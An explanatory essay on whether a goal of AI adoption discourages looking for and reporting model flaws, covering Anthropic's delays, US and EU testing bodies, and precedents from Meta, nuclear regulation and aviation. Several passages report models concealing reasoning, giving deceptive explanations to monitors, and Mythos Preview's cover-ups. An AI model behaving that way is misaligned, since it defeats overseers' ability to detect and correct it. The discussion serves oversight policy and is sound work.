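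News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed by six weeks. The delay applies to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the company's next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead linked the delay to the public release of the company's latest model. Amodei's essay also describes two other delays, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes from this one.

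| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

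The pretraining delay was a precaution, and Amodei said no security incident or specific concern prompted it. The pause in releases was a response to a bad result about misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. A company can discover that such a filter is too weak by trying to get past it, without studying the model's internal activity. So none of the three delays is a clear case of an interpretability finding stopping a deployment.

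Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, and on whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that during the six-week delay, Anthropic is also assessing whether significant new algorithms are safe and can be monitored before it uses them in training. This assessment could matter more for future findings than the delay itself, because a company that has trained a model whose reasoning nobody can follow has lost one way of discovering that something is wrong.

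The delay sets Anthropic back if the original schedule was genuine. Amodei called it substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

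Outsiders can't check the schedule, as the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The post also points out that the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so customers had something new to buy just before the listing.

According to the post, Anthropic had already mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and gave protecting its weights from theft as the reason. This makes the delay more credible, because a company risks legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. Even the sceptical blogger believes that Anthropic moved something. But the company decided on the delay before its shares began trading, so the decision can't show how it behaves under pressure from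 public shareholders.

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or decided that six weeks didn't matter. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, because a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes. A single day's trading is poor evidence of how shareholders would react if the company cancelled a finished model.

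Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait would give interpretability researchers a chance to study a model before it influenced its successors. It is longer than the 24 hours for which Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use, but still a short time to notice something as rare as that model's early cover-ups. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier developer.

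### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees often see a bad finding first but have no power to stop a release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's summary, one worry was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning and that the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training.

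Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* notes that Axios named none of these employees and included no response from executives to that concern. An Anthropic spokesperson did tell Axios that the company might slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

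Two dozen people are a small share of these companies' staff, and those who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But their concern about hidden reasoning matches what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview, which suggests the problem is real. Their fears about profit are harder to assess because they are predictions about how executives will behave. The report includes no case in which a company released a model against the advice of the people who had studied it.

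An employee can resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times describes Amodei's first essay on slowing development as a response. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Publicity can evidently influence a company, but resigning to get it is a poor way to deal with most adverse findings, because a researcher who leaves over one finding has fewer chances to report others.

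Outside evaluators could take some of this burden off employees. Anthropic has given the research organisation METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access. METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. METR published this estimate even though it was uncomfortable for Anthropic, which promises to pace itself.

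This arrangement depends on the company's goodwill. Developers can limit evaluators' access and skip their evaluations, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators have received less than the employee-like access they were promised, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. This conflict is sharpest in white-box work, because an evaluator who can study a model's activity may also learn how the company built it. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw can only advise the company to hold the model back.

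### Voluntary reviews by the US government

In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order on testing frontier models a few hours before its planned announcement. The draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release, if developers agreed, with the National Security Agency conducting classified evaluations. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and worried that it could harm American companies competing with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Concern about slowing the industry therefore delayed the evaluations before they could produce any findings.

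The Trump administration finalised a voluntary AI testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore can't tell what officials are supposed to do when a model does badly in testing. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer could presumably release the model anyway, unless the government used some other power to stop it.

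CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, lost much of its public role in the same months. In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop issuing public reports while the government implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. CAISI had also followed White House instructions to remove an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It continued to evaluate models and coordinate with other agencies.

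The unit has had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the unit's parent body, took over as acting director. The unit is also short of money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan.

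By October the unit had become CAISSI, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the unit's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, according to CNA. In November, AP's sources said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

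Some observers welcome the move because it could give CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics told AP that officials might alter or tone down its findings in deference to the industry. Both could happen, and a bad finding would then be more likely to reach someone with the power to act on it but less likely to reach anyone else.

The move would not free CAISSI from a mandate to promote AI adoption. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with ensuring safety, and that some lawmakers have considered moving the unit to the departments of Energy, War or State. But the White House also wants to promote AI. When AP asked about CAISSI, the White House's statement stressed continued American leadership. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation,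 whichever office runs it.

### Reasons for keeping results secret

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explained how a model broke into a web browser could help attackers do the same. The National Security Agency may know of software weaknesses that it doesn't want to reveal by testing for them openly. Secrecy can also keep developers from training their models to pass a particular test.

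These reasons apply much less to findings that a system reasons badly. If CAISI learned that a model for assessing benefit claims relied on a claimant's neighbourhood, it could publish this without helping any attacker. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly.

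Even for dangerous capabilities, an agency could publish its verdict and keep the method secret. Buyers would learn a lot from a notice that a model had failed a cyber test and that its developer had delayed the release, while attackers would learn very little. Without such notices, buyers can't distinguish a model that passed from one that failed, so secrecy weakens the administration's own argument for funding the research, which is that it would support adoption.

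Government testing methods also need work. AP reports that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, who researches such tests, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether it had booked the right flight, so they could miss a huge mistake along the way. An inspector who can read every step the agent took is more likely to notice such a mistake, even without access to the model's weights.

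### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the administration showed that it can stop a model even though its testing regime is voluntary. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access to them closed. The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Its power to control exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which serves national security and foreign policy, so the government acted without a law on AI safety.

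The main reason was probably the risk of cyberattacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the ability of Anthropic's Mythos models to carry out such attacks had already upset the administration's hands-off approach to AI. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a finding about the models' internals was a factor.

CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it describes as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and by July Fable 5 was on general release. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6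 before approving it, and CAISI again had only a marginal role in the decision.

A government that can act this fast could prevent a great deal of harm. But developers can't tell what result would trigger a suspension or what evidence would end one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials stopped a model because of its dangers or because of a quarrel with its maker. A quarrel is a plausible motive, since reports attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. CAISI's technical staff were in the best position to judge the evidence, but Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to listen to them.

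Export controls are also poorly suited to most adverse findings, because they restrict access to a product on grounds of security or foreign policy. A weld classifier that relies on chalk marks may endanger every bridge it helps to build, but that isn't normally a reason to control its export.

### Agencies that use AI

A federal agency that buys an AI system can refuse to use it, whatever the developer decides. The White House Office of Management and Budget set out the main rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, whose duties include promoting the use of AI and overseeing the safeguards for high-impact systems. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

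For a high-impact system, the agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. People affected by its decisions must have a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place and must stop using any high-impact system that lacks them, which makes this one of the few rules anywhere that require an agency to stop using a system after a bad assessment.

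However, the chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, may waive any of the safeguards for a particular system. She must determine in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or be an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. She must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary. These conditions make a waiver harder to hide, but her duties still conflict, much like those of the official in the earlier example who earned credit for every system in use.

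Some waivers would be sensible. If a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital depended on a model that warned of sepsis, switching it off at the deadline might harm more patients than leaving it on for another month. But the Dutch probation service made a similar argument when it kept using OxRec, and officers used the faulty software for another seven months. A waiver with a short time limit would suit such cases better than one that lasts until somebody reviews it.

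The memorandum doesn't require agencies to look inside a model. An agency without access to the model or its code can test the system by sending it questions and observing the answers. A bad finding from inspecting the model's internals would therefore reach the chief AI officer only if the seller or a researcher reported it. Limited pilots can also be exempt from the safeguards. This exemption makes some sense because pilots are a good way to discover flaws, and Amsterdam found the reversed bias in Smart Check through one. But the people in a pilot are real applicants, so they need a right of appeal as much as later applicants do.

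The memorandum does not cover national security systems such as the targeting aid, so military officials would decide under their own procedures whether to deploy it.

### Stronger powers in Europe, and proposals for the United States

The European Commission has broader formal powers than any American body that tests AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access to the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. This access could let inspectors confirm a finding that a developer had played down.

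If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. Fines this large might change the decision of a developer that would otherwise bear only a fifth of the harm from its models.

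The Commission isn't required to use these powers. It would also need staff who could interpret a probe or an activation patching experiment well enough to defend the result against a company that knew the model far better. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop the developer from using it in its own offices in California.

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence than its American counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, more than three times its staff and close links with the rest of the British government. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers have little reason to ignore a competent tester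 that may find flaws before attackers do, even if it can't order them to do anything. But this incentive is strongest for flaws they want to fix anyway, and it gives them no reason to give up a profitable model.

Members of Congress have proposed the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the role of CAISI, the American unit, into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to sideline the unit. A more ambitious congressional draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, so it could still release a model the auditor had found unfit for release.

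Amodei's November proposals go further. He would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a commercial release, internal deployment or further training if they judged the risk unacceptable. He also discusses slowing development, either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second approach because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. Under such a rule, interpretability researchers could shorten a pause by showing that a model was safe, or extend it by finding that it was not.

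Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the tests and audits would have "teeth". The leading developers already test their models and let others test them, so a law would add little unless it specified which results block a release. A regulator could set thresholds for dangerous capabilities fairly easily, since testers can observe whether a model completes a cyberattack. Setting a threshold for concealment would be much harder, because no one knows much about the detectors' error rates. If a law left such findings to the regulator's judgement, people would need to trust that judgement. Amodei suggested that CAISSI could decide when a pause is warranted, but in November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

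## Whether a goal of adoption discourages looking for flaws

A regulator can block a model for concealing things only if somebody has looked for concealment. Critics of the adoption rationale fear that organisations eager for people to use AI will look less hard. No published study seems to have tested whether the rationale has this effect on interpretability research, although a test would be fairly easy to design. A funder could give fifty teams the same model with planted flaws, tell half of them that the work is meant to speed adoption and the other half that it will decide whether a ministry buys the model, and compare the flaws each group reports. Until somebody does this, the evidence has to come from other settings, beginning with laboratory experiments.

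### Experiments on people who prefer not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang described the standard experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). A player chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. Her choice also determines whether another person gets $1 or $5, but at first she can't see which option is better for him. In one version, B gives him the $5, so being kind costs her a dollar. In the other, A is better for both of them. She can click a button for free to find out which version she is playing.

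*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 per cent of players didn't click. Some of them may have been selfish people who would have taken the $6 whatever they learned. But the researchers also ran a version in which players knew from the start that giving up a dollar would help, and enough of those players gave it up to make the 44 per cent surprising. Apparently, some people prefer not to know the facts because knowing them would lead them to be generous.

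The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it with a double-blind design. Grossman and Hua found that, across 14 studies using the game, 1,492 of 3,332 players (45 per cent) stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a broader meta-analysis led by Linh Vu, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result.

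The share of players who stayed ignorant varied widely around the average, from 16 to 73 per cent across the 14 studies. Studies with Norwegian participants, studies with donations and studies in settings that depended on trust found no effect. People avoid information less when it is easy to get and when fairness would cost them little, and more when they are short of time. Some are just inattentive rather than avoiding it deliberately. The default also matters a great deal. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when players had to ask for the information, less common when they had to choose one way or the other, and rarest when they saw it unless they declined. A developer could apply this by having researchers study every new model's internals unless an executive cancels the study in writing.

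### Loan officers who skipped the explanation

Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) addressed the question more directly by letting people avoid explanations of an AI system. He recruited 2,512 participants online, according to Recruiting News Network. They acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Some participants earned a bonus that depended on repayment, while others were paid regardless of it.

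Participants with the bonus could lose money by reading an explanation, because people who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation, which was the profitable one. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation. Participants with the bonus were more likely than the others to choose the scores and less likely to choose an explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap nearly vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants were evidently trying to avoid learning about discrimination, not to avoid extra reading.

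The bonus resembles the credit that an official might receive for every system in use, so this result is the best evidence that such a reward makes people less willing to look for flaws. But the effect of pay was modest, at 10 points. More than half of all participants skipped the explanation, so most of those who skipped it must have had some other reason.

Chan's second experiment suggests that one such reason is that people don't realise how useful an explanation could be. Participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had spent two years out of work. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because anyone who learned that the AI was penalising the gap could now dismiss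 the label. Instead, the amount people would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. Only when Chan led them through the reasoning did it rise, by 23.7 per cent. A programme office could similarly leave interpretability out of its budget because nobody there sees what it would add.

### From a player to an organisation

In these experiments, the same person decides whether to look and has to live with what she learns. In a company, interpretability researchers earn their pay and reputation by finding things, while a manager who might lose a sale decides whether they get time with the model. She can refuse them for commercial reasons without feeling any moral conflict. But the researchers may also tell her about a flaw whether or not she wants to know.

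Some features of an organisation could make it easier to stay ignorant of flaws. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that a person can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all her peers share it. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which ignorance protected people from blame, which is useful at work. Software can also discard unwelcome findings, so that no employee has to decide to ignore them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) imagines a bank that automatically discards any explanation showing that its credit model used information the law forbids.

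The laboratory games involve tiny sums, and it is hard to say how larger ones would change people's behavior. People avoid information more when fairness is expensive, so managers might be very reluctant to look for flaws that could force them to withdraw a $100 million product. But a company that ships a flawed model may face lawsuits and angry customers, whereas a player who stays ignorant loses nothing. The games can't show how often companies avoid information, but they do show that decent people sometimes choose not to read a free and relevant fact because it would oblige them to act. Critics of the adoption rationale therefore don't need to assume bad faith.

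### The study that Meta stopped

In 2020, Meta looked for harm in one of its own products. Its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes the project from a filing in a lawsuit by US school districts. According to internal documents quoted there, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

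The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the result. They say Meta declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, although one employee privately insisted they were valid. They also allege that, despite this work, Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

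Meta denies suppressing its research. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the districts rely on cherry-picked quotations. In a post quoted by LegalReader, he said that people who leave Facebook may report feeling better simply because they expect to, and that Meta had designed the study in stages to overcome this problem. According to Stone, the first stage was a pilot that showed the design didn't work, so Meta did not continue the study.

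This objection is serious because nobody can give people a placebo for leaving Facebook. It might even explain why a bad result would end the project when a good one would not. People tend to report the improvement they expect, so an improvement is hard to interpret, whereas a failure to improve would have been informative. But a company that badly wanted the answer could have tried another design. The documents cited in the filing were not public when the allegations appeared in November 2025, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone objected that the districts wanted to unseal too much. The filing alone can't show whether the method or the result ended the study.

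The case does show that a company's own research can be used against it. If Meta had never run the pilot, the school districts would have had no results to obtain. The districts are also suing Google, TikTok and Snapchat, but their allegations against those companies are less detailed, possibly because the companies did less harm or because they left fewer records of it. A lawyer advising an AI developer could easily settle on the second explanation and recommend that its researchers study less, or at least write less down.

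### The reactor study that the Atomic Energy Commission kept back

In 1954, Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the duty both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the AEC handled an unwelcome study. Walker wrote the book as a historian at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, with full access to its records.

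In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would insure reactor owners against a catastrophe, and it wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory, an AEC contractor, estimated in a report known as WASH-740 that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. The scientists considered such an accident extremely unlikely, but their estimates of the chance ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. Congress passed the act after receiving the report.

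The AEC's authority to insure new reactors was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Representative Chet Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the accident study before it requested an extension. Commissioner James Ramey said yes. The AEC again hired Brookhaven and formed a steering committee under Clifford Beck, the senior technical official on its regulatory staff.

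Some committee members expected better results than in 1957 because engineers had since learned a lot about reactors. But the new reactors were much larger and contained more radioactive material. Brookhaven also declined to assume that emergency systems would work, because its task was to describe the worst accident that nobody could prove impossible.

| Worst case | 1957 study | Unpublished update of 1964–65 |
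|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100–200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 in an early estimate, later left out |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

The results put the AEC in an awkward position. It needed a frightening estimate to justify government insurance, because an accident contained by the safety systems would require hardly any. But it also wanted companies to build reactors, and it feared that the coal industry would use the figures against nuclear power. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that developed reactors, proposed changing the study's rules to cover "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst ones. Beck agreed with a colleague that they couldn't ignore results just because they were unpleasant. But in December 1964 he suggested publishing a short summary without numbers and releasing the calculations several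 months later.

Officials hoped that a low probability would make the damage less alarming. The AEC asked a consulting firm, Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. The firm was 95 per cent certain that it was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. This says more about the shortage of data than about the danger. If the chance were exactly one in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be

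(1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so a clean record of that length could not support a much more reassuring claim. The firm thought the real chance was smaller. But as Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, observes, one in 500 would allow two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors.

Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, whose chairman wanted the AEC to give Congress only a brief statement. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, disagreed and urged his colleagues to publish. The AEC was considering applications for reactors in cities while telling Congress that the industry could not bear the risk of an accident. Palfrey said the AEC was in effect calling the risk small enough for city residents but too large for the manufacturers.

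Palfrey lost the argument and went along with the decision. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent Congress a two-page letter after showing Holifield a draft. Seaborg wrote that accidents had become even less likely and that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but gave no figures. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on Brookhaven's work. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked for the new report, Palfrey replied that none existed or was planned. Congress extended the insurance for another ten years.

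Nobody had stopped the Brookhaven scientists from looking for flaws. The AEC's wish to promote reactors mainly affected what it told other people afterwards. Walker concludes that the agency's commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulation. He also thinks the update contained no major technical insight, so engineers lost little when the AEC withheld it. But people deciding whether to accept a reactor near their homes didn't learn how large the worst case had become.

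But the episode seems to have discouraged the AEC from looking for flaws later on. When the AEC planned another accident study in 1972, Ramey remembered the trouble over the update. According to Wellock, he said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He didn't want the new team to estimate the consequences of accidents until it had produced convincing probabilities, and the commissioners at first agreed to limit that part of the work.

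### Giving the two duties to different agencies

The AEC released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for it. The following year Congress abolished the AEC, giving safety regulation to a new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency. The AEC had other problems besides the hidden study. A court had rebuked it in 1971 for neglecting environmental risks, and in 1972 opponents accused it of stifling an employee who disagreed with its position on emergency cooling.

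It is hard to measure how much the separation helped, because environmental laws and public opinion were changing at the same time. In 1979 the NRC partly rejected the AEC's second accident study, whose summary had compared reactors favourably with other hazards. An agency with a duty to promote reactors would probably have found that harder. Still, the rejection came four years after the study was published, and only after intense outside criticism.

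The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went through a milder change. It had a duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed all 110 people on board, Congress removed the duty to promote and told the agency to treat safety as its highest priority. The FAA still relied on manufacturers for expertise. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and the FAA approved the aircraft without fully understanding a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A regulator with no duty to promote adoption can still miss a flaw if it depends on the manufacturer to tell it where to look. CAISI, the US testing unit since renamed CAISSI, would have the same problem wherever the government put it, because it sees only what developers share.

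### What the hope of adoption has paid for

Supporters of the adoption rationale can also cite the AEC's history. The AEC's leaders commissioned the second accident study largely to reassure the public. One of them thought it would "bury" WASH-740, and Norman Rasmussen, the professor in charge, told Congress in 1973 that he expected the results to be fairly favourable to nuclear power. The study cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts, and the AEC might never have paid for it without the hope of winning over the public.

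Rasmussen's team listed the ways components could fail, traced the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, and combined their probabilities. The draft of August 1974 put the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000, about 59 times the one-in-a-million chance that experts had usually assumed for a meltdown. Most of the risk came from apparently minor events, such as small pipe breaks and human error, rather than from the huge failures that regulators had planned for. The study had serious flaws, including bad calculations and incomplete data, but it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the NRC used its insights after the accident.

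A programme meant to build confidence can therefore produce adverse findings, as long as its researchers use a method that can produce results they don't expect. AI Forge might produce such findings too, since its research agenda includes predicting failures and tracing their causes.

Suppose that ten interpretability projects would go ahead without the adoption rationale, that each would produce one adverse finding, and that 80 per cent of the findings would reach someone able to act on them. Suppose also that the rationale attracts funding for ten more projects but reduces that share to 50 per cent for all twenty. Decision-makers would then hear of ten flaws instead of eight. By this measure, the rationale would do more harm than good only if the share fell below 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but critics need to show that the rationale suppresses more findings than the extra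 funding produces.

Commercial developers also publish some bad news. Anthropic, for example, has published evidence of cover-ups by its own models. It wanted customers for those models when it paid for this work, so wanting to sell AI doesn't prevent a company from looking for flaws. It may even encourage a company to look, because a reputation for candour can attract cautious customers. However, these publications can't show how much more Anthropic would have looked for, or disclosed, if it had nothing to sell.

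### Liability, secrecy and cost

An organisation may have reasons other than adoption not to look for flaws or report them. Meta could have stopped Project Mercury because it feared lawsuits as easily as because it wanted more users. A company would still fear lawsuits if it had no plans to grow or if governments stopped promoting AI. Outsiders can also mistake secrecy for promotion. When officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports, they may have been protecting sensitive methods, sparing the industry embarrassment, or both.

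Teams probably skip interpretability work most often because it takes time they could spend on something else. A team might study a model's internal activity for three months and get an inconclusive result. Chan's second experiment suggests that people also undervalue explanations even when they have no motive to avoid them. A lack of funding for interpretability is therefore weak evidence that anyone feared what the work would show.

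Two pieces of evidence are harder to explain in these ways. Chan's participants faced no lawsuits and had no secrets to protect, yet the bonus made them less willing to see why the AI had rated a borrower as it did. And by 1965 the AEC had largely completed drafts of its study, so cost can't explain why it withheld them. Its officials wrote that they did so because opponents of nuclear power would use the figures. A goal of adoption therefore seems able to discourage people from looking for flaws and, more clearly, from reporting them. But the effect in Chan's experiment was moderate, and the AEC was an unusually powerful agency with a rival industry campaigning against it. Neither case shows how large the effect would be in an AI company or a defence programme.

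### Safeguards for people who look

Medicine has long experience with commitments to publish. Researchers who run a clinical trial now usually register it in advance and state what they will measure, so that they can't quietly change the question or drop the trial when the answer disappoints them. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart trials funded by the US government before and after researchers had to register them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other research practices changed over the same period, but the fall is consistent with earlier researchers having had more freedom to choose which results to emphasise.

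An interpretability team could register the model, the methods and the threshold for raising a concern, and promise to publish the outcome by a fixed date, withholding details that would help attackers. Such a promise would have made the AEC's two-page letter much harder to defend. But based on economic models of disclosure, a developer that must publish whatever it finds may decide not to look. The commitment therefore works best when someone other than the developer initiates the study, as Holifield did when he asked for the update.

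Separate funding can help when a goal of adoption discourages looking for flaws. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. It chooses its own research and publishes the results, whichever side they favour. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it reported that the original findings largely held, a result unfavourable to the motor industry. AI developers could pay into a similar fund without choosing which models it studied. The fund's researchers would also need white-box access, which money alone wouldn't guarantee.

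Aviation has the best-known system of protected reporting. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Another airline's pilots had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told their company, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The FAA then set up a programme to collect such reports, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run it since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

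A reporting system for AI could let an engineer report a suspicious internal finding to a body that neither sells nor promotes models. Its tone would also matter. Vu warns that a strong moral emphasis can threaten people's self-image and make them more inclined to stay ignorant, though she wants further research on this. Engineers might therefore report more if the system treated an adverse finding as routine rather than as an accusation against colleagues.

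Anonymity would be harder to protect than it is in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes in the same aircraft, but only a handful of people may have studied a particular feature in an unreleased model. Their employer could guess from the report's technical details who had written it. Laws against retaliation would therefore have to provide much of the protection that pilots get from having their names removed.
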